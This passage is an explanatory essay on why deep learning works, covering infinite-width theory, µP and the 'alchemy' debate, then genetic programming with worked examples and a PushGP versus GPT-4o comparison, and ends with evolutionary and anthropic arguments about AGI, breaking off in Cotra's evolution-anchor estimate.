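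Double descent is a limited explanation because it describes the shape of a curve without predicting how low the second descent will go. In a 2023 study, Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that for several simpler methods the second descent disappears when researchers measure capacity by the effective number of parameters instead of the raw number, though they did not cover deep learning. In the small example above, the larger model did well only because the correct weights happened to be small. If the output had really been three times the second input minus the first, both recorded outputs would have been correct, and the smaller model would have been exactly right while the larger one was wrong.

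Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, find that most current explanations of why large networks generalise rely on a claim that classical theory doesn't establish. These explanations hold that many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, that training tends to find the simpler ones, and that simpler ones do better on new data. Researchers have proved versions of the second claim for linear models, where gradient descent tends to find small weights. Classical theory doesn't establish the third claim, although it seems to, because the claim resembles Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole set of rules, and they don't show that one simple rule within a large set will do better than a complicated one.

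Simplicity is also hard to define for a single rule, because a rule that is short in one mathematical language may be long in another. Counting adjustable parameters isn't a reliable measure either, since the family of curves sin(ax) has only one parameter but infinite capacity. Some newer bounds give useful guarantees for individual networks that compress well, but these bounds are tight only if a compressible network can fit the data, so they depend on an assumption about the data.

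Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the preference for simplicity but endorse none of them. Perhaps the world is simple, but this is a sweeping claim, and using deep learning's success as evidence for it would make the explanation circular. Perhaps people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or perhaps the preference suits only some kinds of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that photographs share particular statistical regularities that deep networks are good at finding. This last justification is the easiest to test. It also bears on deep learning's future, since a method that works because it suits certain data may do worse on other data.

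### Networks of infinite width

Another line of work simplifies the mathematics by assuming that each layer of a network has infinitely many units. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and apply to real containers of gas.

The main result involves the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. For example, one step of gradient descent raised the output of the six-weight network with inputs 1 and 2 from 1.5 to 2.028. The slopes of the output with respect to the six weights are 2, 4, −1, −2, 1 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 26.25. The step moved each weight by 0.02 times its slope, so the output should rise by 0.02 × 26.25 = 0.525, to 2.025. The actual figure is slightly higher because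 the slopes change as the weights move.

The same method works for a different input. For inputs 2 and 1, the slopes are 4, 2, −2, −1, 1.25 and 1.75. Multiplying each by its counterpart in the first list and adding the products gives 22.125, the value of the kernel for the first input and this one. The step should therefore raise the second output by 0.02 × 22.125, or about 0.443, and the actual rise is 0.445.

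In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that this small discrepancy disappears in an infinitely wide network whose starting weights are scaled in the usual way. Each weight moves so little that the slopes never change, but so many weights move that the output can still change a lot. The kernel therefore stays fixed throughout training, and an exact formula describes the final network if the steps are small and the error is a squared difference. For these networks, theory comes close to what a settled theory would provide, because researchers with enough information about the data can use the formula to predict test error, and the predictions match experiments on networks close to this limit.

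Most useful networks are not close to this case. If the slopes never change, the hidden units' outputs for a given image barely change, and the network learns no new features. AlexNet beat its rivals largely by learning features. Theory based on the fixed kernel also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

Theorists later found another infinite limit in which features do change. In this limit the output weights start much smaller, so the other weights have to move further. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed a similar contrast in a network with 200 hidden units, which they trained to imitate a network with three. The 200 units clustered around the directions of the three when the output had a small multiplier, but with a large one the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. The limit in which features change is more realistic, but researchers have solved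 it only in special cases.

It has still produced the theory's most practical result, a set of rules for carrying training settings from small networks to large ones. The best learning rate, or step size, for a small network can ruin the training of a large one. If a unit has 100 inputs of about 1 and every weight rises by 0.001, its total rises by about 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the same steps raise its total by about 10. The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, adjusts each layer's starting weights and step sizes according to width, so that features change at a similar rate at any width. In tests on transformers, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard rules but stayed almost constant under µP. Developers can therefore search for good settings on a small model, which takes less computation, and use them on a large one.

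The rules specify how to adjust a setting as a network widens, but finding the initial setting still takes trial and error, and the rules don't predict how good the network will be. The mathematics is strictly valid only at infinite width. It does not fully explain why the rules work so well at practical widths, where theorists have only begun to study how quickly the best settings stabilise as width increases.

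### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues treat these results as part of an emerging science they call "learning mechanics". The name comes from physics, because the slopes move a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move objects. The proposed theory would not track each of billions of weights, just as a theory of gases doesn't track each molecule. It is meant to predict overall quantities, such as the error, accurately for typical networks, whereas classical learning theory concerns guarantees that hold in the worst case. They want to start from the basic description of training, make numerical predictions that experiments can test, help engineers, and state where the theory stops applying.

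They collect five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible, including simplified networks that can be solved exactly, infinite limits, and rules such as µP for choosing training settings. Deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear function, are an example of the first kind. They can be solved exactly in some cases, and the solutions show that they learn the strongest patterns in the data first.

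The fourth is a collection of simple empirical laws, including scaling laws. A less familiar law concerns the curvature of the error, which is how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, each training step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − (learning rate × curvature). Steps are stable only while the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, that limit is 200. At a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, so every step overshoots the bottom and lands further away. When researchers train ordinary networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature rises to about the limit and stays there. Theorists can now explain why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

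The last kind of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. If the details of a design matter little, a simple explanation may cover many designs. However, a 2026 study found that how similar networks' internal representations appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

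The evidence makes a good case that training follows regular patterns, but it does not yet amount to one theory. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the gaps and admit that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". Nobody can reliably predict the exponents of a scaling law from the data and the network's design. No general solution exists for networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs, as all useful ones are. Researchers don't agree on what a "feature" is, and they don't know why some versions of gradient descent consistently beat others at training language models. The idea that real networks approximate infinite ones is still unproven. Simon and colleagues expect the field to resolve these and other open problems within about a decade. They answer the objection that researchers have already tried for decades by pointing to the larger field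 and the new phenomena that large models have revealed. Their hope is reasonable, but they work on the theory themselves, and their evidence does not justify the certainty of the "will" in their title.

### The charge of alchemy

The comparison of machine learning to alchemy became famous in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked but that nobody properly understood. He was partly worried about safety. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for "photo-sharing services" but not for the more important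 systems that people were starting to build.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. LeCun, who had helped develop convolutional networks in the 1980s, argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as with the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He also warned that the demand for theory had once led researchers to neglect neural networks. Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let researchers share what they had learned. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed, among other things, that researchers remove the parts of a new method one at a time to see which matter.

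Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a researcher whom VentureBeat interviewed, objected to LeCun's examples, arguing that earlier engineering rested on natural science. The history of the steam engine partly supports his objection. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used one in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, but it worked by atmospheric pressure, which scientists had studied since the 1640s. Deep learning also rests on calculus, statistics and optimisation theory, but it has no equivalent of Carnot's theory.

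Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, asks why people call deep learning alchemy when they don't say the same of medicine, which also uses treatments that nobody fully understands. He answers that deep learning has no agreed levels of explanation. A biologist can usually tell whether a question concerns molecules, cells or organs. When a network behaves oddly, the cause could be single units, interactions between layers, the training process, the data or a mixture of these. The quantities inside a network also have no obvious meaning, unlike an electron's mass and spin.

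Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that testing has replaced understanding. Developers measure a model on benchmarks, change it, and keep the changes that improve its score. This can produce rapid progress without a theory, but only on what the tests measure. His example is image classifiers that recognise cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach.

### Whether a missing theory makes a method replaceable

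The argument that deep learning is vulnerable because nobody can explain it has some truth. Without a theory, nobody can rule out that the scaling curves will flatten at the next tenfold increase in computation, or that another method could get the same results with a thousandth of the resources. Laws fitted to data sometimes fail outside the range of that data. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to its load until the load is too heavy, and then it deforms permanently.

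Cryptography before modern theory is a more worrying comparison. People considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable for about three centuries because attempts to break it kept failing. Then a general method of attack appeared in the 1860s. LeCun's examples include only inventions that lasted, so they leave out cases like this.

But the same ignorance means nobody can rule out decades of further improvement. A law can also give accurate predictions before anyone explains it. Johannes Kepler published his laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619, and astronomers used them for decades before Isaac Newton explained them in 1687. Scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that they will hold for the next tenfold increase in scale, but much weaker evidence that they will hold for a millionfold increase.

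Deep learning overtook symbolic programs and support vector machines even though both were better understood. Researchers could trace every step of a symbolic program, and support vector machines had mathematical guarantees. These few cases can't establish a general rule, but they make it hard to treat missing theory as a sign that a method is easy to replace. Nguyen concludes from the same history that the present imbalance between performance and understanding is not inevitable and "may not persist in future paradigms". That is a fair point about what a successor to deep learning might be like, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

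Having a theory doesn't protect a method from being replaced either. Carnot's work explained the steam engine and set a maximum efficiency for every engine that runs on heat. Rudolf Diesel later used that theory to design an engine that helped replace steam. Researchers could likewise use a good theory of deep learning to build something better, or they could use it to make deep networks cheaper to train and extend deep learning's lead.

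The theory that Simon and colleagues hope for would also be narrower than Carnot's, since it would cover only networks trained by gradient descent. We couldn't use it to tell whether evolved programs would do better. The gap in our understanding of deep learning doesn't favour any particular rival either, since the theory of genetic programming is also incomplete, and supporters of whole-brain emulation say that copying a brain requires no theory of intelligence.

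A more useful argument for a rival would identify a kind of problem on which deep learning's built-in preferences are wrong. A 2025 study by Damien Teney and colleagues, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, gives a modest example. It found that ReLU networks' preference for simplicity is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Changing the function that each unit applies can change this preference, so the finding may improve neural networks before it helps any other method.

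## How genetic programming evolves programs, and how well it does

Genetic programming (GP) starts with random programs and makes new ones by altering and combining those that score best. Its users have to supply a way of scoring every attempt, but they don't have to know beforehand what a successful program will look like.

Nichael Cramer published an early version of genetic programming in 1985 that evolved programs to multiply two numbers. Langdon notes in *Genetic Programming entries for Nichael Lynn Cramer* that Cramer first wrote programs as lists of statements. These recombined badly, so he switched to tree-shaped programs and exchanged branches between them. He also used the score to limit the length of programs, and stopped any that ran too long. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* developed the idea into a general method and made it widely known.

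GP is one of several evolutionary methods. A genetic algorithm usually evolves a string of fixed length, such as a list of ten measurements for an antenna, and a person decides beforehand what each position means. Evolving a neural network's weights is similar, because the search changes a long list of numbers while the network's design usually stays fixed. In GP, each candidate is a program, and its size and structure can change too.

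### The algorithm step by step

The standard form of GP represents a program as a tree (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, 2008). The tree for x·x + 1 has a plus sign at the top. Below it are the number 1 and a multiplication sign with two x's under it. The ends of the branches are inputs or constants, and everything above them is a function.

The user chooses which functions, inputs and constants the trees may contain, and this choice determines which programs the search can find. Because GP moves branches around, every function must accept any value that another function returns. For example, dividing by zero would crash a program, so many systems return 1 instead. Users usually evolve programs in a small language suited to the problem rather than in the full languages that human programmers use.

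The first generation is random. In a common method, every branch in half of the trees extends to a depth limit, while branches in the other half may stop earlier. The limit varies from tree to tree. Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500.

The computer then runs every program on a set of test inputs, called fitness cases, and typically adds up the errors. To choose a parent, it can hold a tournament, drawing a few programs at random and taking the best. The outcome depends only on which program is better, not by how much, so one outstanding program can't fill the next generation with its offspring, and average programs still have some chance of becoming parents.

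Crossover copies one parent and replaces a random branch of the copy with a random branch copied from a second parent. Mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one, or changes a single function, input or constant. Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the new programs and mutation about 1%, and the rest are unchanged copies of selected programs.

The cycle repeats until some program is good enough or the run reaches a limit. In 2008 the usual limit was between 10 and 50 generations, because a run that hadn't succeeded by then was unlikely to do so in a reasonable time. The system returns the best program it has found. Another run with different random numbers may return a different one, or fail.

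### A worked example

Suppose the task is to find a program that computes x² + x + 1, given only the correct output for each of four inputs. Two candidates in the population are x·x + 1 and x + (x + 1).

| Input x | Correct output | x·x + 1 | Error | x + (x + 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
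| Total | | | 4 | | 4 |

Both candidates have a total error of 4. Crossover can copy the first and replace its 1 with the branch (x + 1) from the second. The result is x·x + (x + 1), which is exactly right.

Each parent tree has five points where a branch begins, so crossover could put a branch of the second parent into the first in 25 ways. Three of them give the target, since replacing either x in x·x with (x + 1) also works. Eleven give programs with the same total error as their parents, and the other eleven give worse programs. None of the 25 programs has a total error of 1, 2 or 3, so the search either solves the problem in this step or makes no measurable progress.

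It is also unusual for a solution to be one step away. Poli and colleagues, who use the same target in an example with a population of four, warn that real runs are far more complicated and may never find an exact answer.

### Judging programs case by case

Adding up the errors hides a difference between the two parents. Their errors on the four cases are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 2, 0, 0, 2, so the first is better at x = −1 and the second is better at x = 1. Lexicase selection, which Thomas Helmuth, Lee Spector and James Matheson described in detail in 2014, uses this information. To choose each parent, it does the following:

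1. It puts the fitness cases in a random order.
2. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case.
3. It repeats this with the next case, using the programs that remain, until one program is left or the cases run out. If several are left, it picks one at random.

The two candidates tie on x = 0 and x = 2. The first wins if x = −1 comes before x = 1 in the random order, and the second wins otherwise, so each has an even chance.

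A third candidate shows how lexicase selection differs from selection by total error. The program that always returns 1 has errors of 0, 0, 2 and 6, for a total of 8, so it would lose a tournament to either of the other two. Under lexicase selection, it wins whenever x = −1 comes before both x = 1 and x = 2, which happens a third of the time. The second candidate's chance stays at a half, and the first candidate's drops to a sixth.

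Keeping such a program is useful if the task has several parts, because a program that handles one part perfectly may contain a branch that other programs need. The drawback is that some parents, like this one, perform poorly overall. In practice the method has helped. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a set of 25 programming tasks called PSB2, Helmuth and Spector solved 13 with standard lexicase selection and 17 with a version that uses a random sample of the cases in each generation.

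### What holds GP back

The small changes that gradient descent makes to a network usually change its output only slightly, but a small change to a program can change its output a lot. Replacing the multiplication sign in x·x + 1 with a plus sign changes every output except the ones at x = 0 and x = 2, and in a longer program one wrong instruction near the start can spoil everything that follows. Programs that call themselves are especially fragile because they need correct rules both for when to stop and for how to continue. A program with only one of these usually scores no better than a program with neither.

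More generally, a program's score may not reflect how close it is to a solution. An even-parity program should report whether the number of ones among its inputs is even. With 22 inputs, there are 4,194,304 cases. Any program that ignores even one input gets exactly half of them right, because changing that input changes the correct answer but not the program's answer. A program that correctly computes the parity of 21 inputs therefore gets the same score as one that always answers "yes", so selection doesn't favor it.

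Without a useful score, the search has to rely on luck, and there are too many possible programs for that to work. *ReaComp* (2026) gives an example from tasks where the goal is to find a sequence of text replacements using only examples of inputs and outputs. At a billion programs per second, checking every possible sequence for an average task in the easier of two sets would take about 10¹⁷ years. The paper's LLM-written solvers avoid most of this work by comparing each input with its output and taking likely replacements from the differences. Ordinary crossover and mutation change programs without using information about what went wrong, although some newer systems have an LLM propose the changes.

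Even a guided search needs many trials. Poli and colleagues estimate GP's running time by multiplying the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of fitness cases. Hernandez and colleagues used a typical modern set-up, in which a population of 1,000 programs evolves for up to 1,200 generations and each program is tested on 50 cases per generation. One run can therefore require up to 60 million program executions. The work divides easily among many ordinary processors because each program runs independently, but it suits graphics chips less well because different programs execute different instructions.

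The average program size also tends to rise during a run without a matching improvement in fitness, which researchers call bloat. One cause is that useless code protects a program from damage. Suppose a program computes x·x + 1 and then adds (x − x) times a large branch, which always contributes zero. If the branch contains 90 of the program's 100 nodes, a crossover at a random node will leave the output unchanged about nine times in ten, so the offspring will usually be as good as the parent. The offspring of a compact program are often worse than their parent.

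Poli and colleagues emphasise another cause. Crossover produces many very short programs, most of which are too simple to score well. Selection removes them, which raises the average size of the remaining programs. Most systems limit the size or depth of trees, or penalise long programs when scoring fitness. These measures reduce the computation needed, but a strict limit can also exclude the solution.

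### What the schema theorem shows

The worked example suggests that GP should work because selection preserves good pieces of programs and crossover assembles them. Supporters have often cited the schema theorem in favour of this explanation. John Holland proved the original version for genetic algorithms in the 1970s, and others later adapted it to trees.

A schema is a template with gaps. In one version for trees, a gap can stand for any branch, so the template x·x + ? matches both x·x + 1 and x·x + (x + 1). For selection in proportion to fitness, with higher fitness being better, a simplified form of the theorem is:

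expected matches in the next generation ≥ m × (f / F) × (1 − c × d)

Here m is the number of programs that match the template now, f is their average fitness, and F is the average fitness of the whole population. c is the share of offspring that crossover produces, and d is the chance that crossover breaks the template. Suppose 50 programs match, their fitness is 20% above average, and crossover produces 90% of the offspring. If crossover breaks the template one time in ten, the theorem predicts at least 50 × 1.2 × 0.91 = 54.6 matches in the next generation. If it breaks the template one time in five, the minimum falls to 50 × 1.2 × 0.82 = 49.2, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the template will spread.

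The theorem shows that templates tend to spread in the next generation if they go with high fitness and are hard to break. It is much less informative about a whole run, because f, F and d change with the population. It also gives no reason to believe that two good templates will be good when combined. It holds just as well for the parity problem, where almost every program has the same fitness and f / F is close to 1. Later versions, several of them by Poli, give the exact expected number of matches, including new ones created by crossover, but they require detailed information about the current population and still don't show that a run will reach a solution.

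Experiments have not shown a clear advantage for crossover either. Koza left mutation out of his 1992 work to show that GP could succeed without it and was more than a random search. In the later comparisons that Poli and colleagues review, programs that relied on mutation did better than crossover-based GP on some problems, and one study found that the result depended on the problem and the system's details. The version of GP that Hernandez and colleagues tested used no crossover.

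### Results that compete with human work

GP has nevertheless produced original results. The best-known collection comes from the "Humies", an annual competition that since 2004 has given cash prizes for evolved results that compete with human work. The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* lists the rules and entrants. Until 2026 an entry had to meet one of eight criteria, some of them generous. For example, matching a previously patented invention could be enough. The four criteria that replaced them require something closer to a new achievement, such as an invention that would be patentable today or a better solution to a long-standing problem than any human has found.

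The competition is open to every kind of evolutionary computation, so not all of its winners used GP. The 2023 gold award went to a system that searches for faster cryptography code and verifies that the code is correct. The 2024 winner evolved readable programs that find structures in biomedical images, while the 2025 winner used a genetic algorithm and evolved neural networks. Because researchers enter their own best work, the list shows that evolution can sometimes compete with experts, but not how often it fails.

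The gold award for 2026 went to Real, Rossini and colleagues (2023) for *AutoNumerics-Zero*, a project largely from Google. *AutoNumerics-Zero* deals with functions such as 2 to the power x, which a computer must approximate with additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Most of the methods mathematicians have developed for this over several centuries can reach any accuracy if they use enough operations. Real and colleagues asked whether evolution could find shorter programs if the programs needed only about as much accuracy as computers normally use.

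Every program in the first generation was empty. Mutation could insert a random operation, delete one or reconnect one part of the program to another, and there was no crossover. The system scored programs on their accuracy and number of operations, favouring those with the best accuracy for their length, which discouraged bloat. A second evolutionary method, which works on lists of numbers, tuned the constants in each program before the system scored it. A typical search ran for one to four days on between 100 and 10,000 processes.

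The best program for 2 to the power x uses ten operations. With its constants rounded, it first computes u = x + 5,783.53/x and then this:

(1 + 501.10 / (u + 15,141.98/u − 250.55))⁸

At x = 1, u is about 5,784.53 and the expression in the outer brackets is about 1.0905, which is the eighth root of 2. Squaring that three times gives 2. The program thus approximates the function's eighth root, which varies less than the function itself, and then recovers the function with only three more multiplications. Human methods for some related problems also use repeated squaring, but the complete formula appears to be new. Such approximations are usually written as a plain ratio of polynomials or a continued fraction. This formula is neither, and it would need more operations in either form.

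Real and colleagues proved that the evolved program's relative error is always below 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. It is over a million times more accurate than the best earlier approximation they could find with ten operations. The results were worse when they replaced selection with random search or did not tune the constants. In a separate experiment, they scored programs by their speed on a particular chip, and evolution found one that ran more than three times as fast as the best conventional program. It was faster because it triggered an unusual decision in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip.

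For a function called the error function, an established technique was better than the evolved programs at high accuracies, and for another function, a carefully hand-designed approximation came close to the evolved one. The search covered only inputs between 0 and 1. A standard human-designed technique extends the result to other numbers, for example by computing 2 to the power 3.7 as 8 times 2 to the power 0.7.

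This problem avoids most of the difficulties that hold GP back elsewhere. The program is only a few lines long, the correct answers are available in any quantity, and a slightly better approximation gets a slightly better score. Mathematicians can also prove that the result works for inputs the search never tried. Evolving a program to hold a conversation or run a business would offer none of these advantages.

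### GP against a language model

General programming tasks are a better guide to whether GP could compete with deep learning. On PSB1, the older of the two sets of tasks that GP researchers mostly use, GP systems have between them solved 26 of 29 tasks, according to a survey of 54 papers that Hernandez and colleagues cite. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) compared GP with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant based on an LLM. The two solved similar numbers of tasks, but Copilot succeeded more often and its programs were easier to read. However, Copilot had a written description of each task, while GP had only examples of inputs and outputs.

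In August 2025, Hernandez and colleagues made a fairer comparison on PSB2, whose 25 tasks come from coding competitions, puzzle websites and university courses. They tested PushGP, a GP system that evolves programs in a simple language called Push, against OpenAI's GPT-4o. PushGP worked from examples alone, while GPT-4o worked from the same kind of examples, a written description, or both. Each method made 100 attempts at each task, and an attempt succeeded only if the program was right on all 200 training examples and 2,000 further test examples.

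They counted a task as solved if at least one attempt in 100 succeeded. The last two columns below show other measures calculated from their published success counts.

| Method | Tasks with at least 1 success | Tasks with at least 5 successes | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples | 17 | 11 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, examples | 15 | 11 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, description | 13 | 13 | 44% |
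| GPT-4o, both | 18 | 18 | 54% |

PushGP solved more tasks than GPT-4o when both had only examples, but on six of the 17 tasks it solved, it succeeded only one to three times in 100. If a task counts as solved only after at least five successes, PushGP no longer leads, and GPT-4o had the higher average success rate. When GPT-4o was given a description as well as examples, it was far ahead on both measures.

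PushGP and GPT-4o with both kinds of information solved 23 tasks between them, which is the best evidence that the methods complement each other. PushGP alone solved five of these, but on four of the five it succeeded too rarely for the difference from GPT-4o's zero successes to be statistically significant. The exception was a task called Snow Day, which PushGP solved 12 times. PushGP was also much better on a task called Twitter, where it succeeded 56 times and GPT-4o succeeded at most 11 times.

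A success rate of 1% can still be useful, because a user can check each program against the examples and keep trying. A 95% chance of at least one success would take 299 independent runs, which means scoring up to about 360 million programs. Repeated attempts also work for an LLM, but they don't help either method on a task it can't solve at all.

Having fewer training examples hurt PushGP more than GPT-4o. With 50 examples instead of 200, PushGP solved 14 tasks instead of 17. GPT-4o solved 14 instead of 15 when it had only examples, and its totals did not change when it had descriptions.

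Some of GPT-4o's successes may also have come from memory. Most of the tasks come from public websites, and an earlier study by the same group found that GPT-4o did best on problems that appear often online. If so, the test is a less reliable measure of how well GPT-4o can work out a program from examples. This concern doesn't apply to PushGP, which started every search with random programs.

Hernandez and colleagues did not give the two methods equal amounts of computation, although they recommend doing so in future. In one attempt, PushGP could score up to 1.2 million programs, while GPT-4o wrote one. But training GPT-4o had already taken an enormous amount of computation. Hernandez and colleagues put the training of its predecessor, GPT-3, at more than 10²³ FLOP. If each execution of an evolved program takes 1,000 operations, a full PushGP run needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, less than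 a trillionth as many.

PushGP therefore did well for the computation it used, so the resource argument has some force for it. But GPT-4o's developers trained it once for all its tasks, and what it learned from one program can help with the next. Standard GP discards nearly everything at the end of a run. A trillion times more computation would allow a trillion times as many searches, or much longer ones, but neither the schema theorem nor these results show that GP's performance would keep improving as an LLM's does.

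GPT-4o was also an old model by the time of the test. Hernandez and colleagues used the August 2024 version, which predates the reasoning models that now do most AI coding. No comparison of those newer models with GP on PSB2 appears to have been published. The newer models would probably solve more of the tasks from descriptions. Their performance from examples alone is harder to predict, and that is where GPT-4o was weakest and GP has the best chance of remaining competitive.

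## The argument that evolution made intelligence once and could again

The programs that GP has evolved so far are short and narrow. But a much longer process of variation and selection produced human intelligence, and several writers have argued from this that engineers can too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his conclusion that the examples in nature should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), argues that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

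Both versions leave open how engineers would build such an AI. The argument for evolutionary search is more specific:

1. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence.
2. Computers can run variation and selection.
3. Human designers can run them more efficiently than nature did.
4. So evolutionary search can produce AGI at a feasible cost.

Biologists accept the first premise, genetic programming demonstrates the second, and the third is plausible. But the conclusion also assumes that evolution's success on Earth was not a fluke that a second attempt would almost certainly fail to repeat, and that the gain in efficiency is large enough to make a second attempt feasible.

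### Whether Earth was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom question the first of these assumptions by comparing two possibilities. In one, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems upwards, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In both cases, anyone who asks how likely such intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so the fact that it evolved here may tell us nothing about the odds.

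Evolution produced intelligence once, but whether that is evidence it could do so again depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Suppose ten people are created if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone has a number that low after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so you should put the chance of heads at 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The low number cancels this advantage, and the chances are equal.

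If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there are if it is extremely hard to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence therefore favours easy evolution by about that factor, and even evidence favouring the hard case by a trillion trillion to one would barely matter. Observers like us might be more common if evolution were only moderately easy, since very easy evolution would have produced intelligence earlier on most planets and perhaps filled the galaxy with visible aliens. Even so, the assumption almost rules out extreme difficulty.

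The trouble is that this reasoning reaches a near-certain conclusion about biology using hardly any biology. The same assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we initially give that possibility any probability above zero. Someone who accepts such results can also accept the evolutionary argument's claim about luck, but anyone who doesn't will need evidence for that claim from the history of life.

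### What octopuses and crows add

Under the self-sampling assumption, our own ancestors are poor evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, since everything needed to produce us had to happen in their line. Other lines are better evidence because our existence didn't require intelligence to appear in them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow called Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are a third case.

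This convergent evolution, in which separate lines develop the same ability, makes it unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities took extraordinary luck. But it can't rule out luck that all these animals shared. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some obscure feature that later made larger brains possible. Something similar happened with eyes, since very different kinds of eye all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. Crows, elephants and humans may also have benefited from the extinction of the large dinosaurs, if it opened the way for bigger brains on land.

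The evidence also concerns only intelligence well below the human level. Shulman gives three possible readings in his slides: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, it is a hard step up from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the common ancestor happened to have a type of brain that was easy to extend. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that could never scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation. The absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, though, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

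The timing of evolution gives a separate clue to how many unlikely steps led to intelligence. The physicist Brandon Carter defined a hard step as one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet must complete several hard steps in sequence, its chance of finishing by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power of the number of steps. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another billion, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that succeed would do so this early, a figure the economist Robin Hanson also calculated. With a hundred steps, the share would be about one in five billion.

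There were therefore probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the method provides very little information about how hard each step was. On planets where intelligence evolves, a step that would normally take a trillion years takes about as long as one that would normally take ten billion, because planets where either step takes too long never produce intelligence. Carter himself used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare, since it would probably have appeared much sooner if it evolved easily. Ball (2025), in *We Might Not Be So Strange*, describes newer research that makes the steps look less improbable than Carter thought.

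Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without refuting it. Hard steps such as the origin of cells also matter less to engineers, who don't have to repeat them. Shulman and Bostrom consider the amount of computation required a more serious obstacle for evolutionary search in particular.

### Counting the computation

The best-known estimate of that cost comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Her subject was transformative AI (TAI), software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which is a different standard from AGI. She compared the computation needed to train it with several biological quantities. One of these, the evolution anchor, is the total computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons:

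- **Number of nervous systems.** Most animals are tiny, and nematode worms alone number between 10²⁰ and 10²². Cotra assumed a population of 10²¹.
- **Computation in each.** One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed 10,000 FLOP per second per animal.
- **Time.** Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

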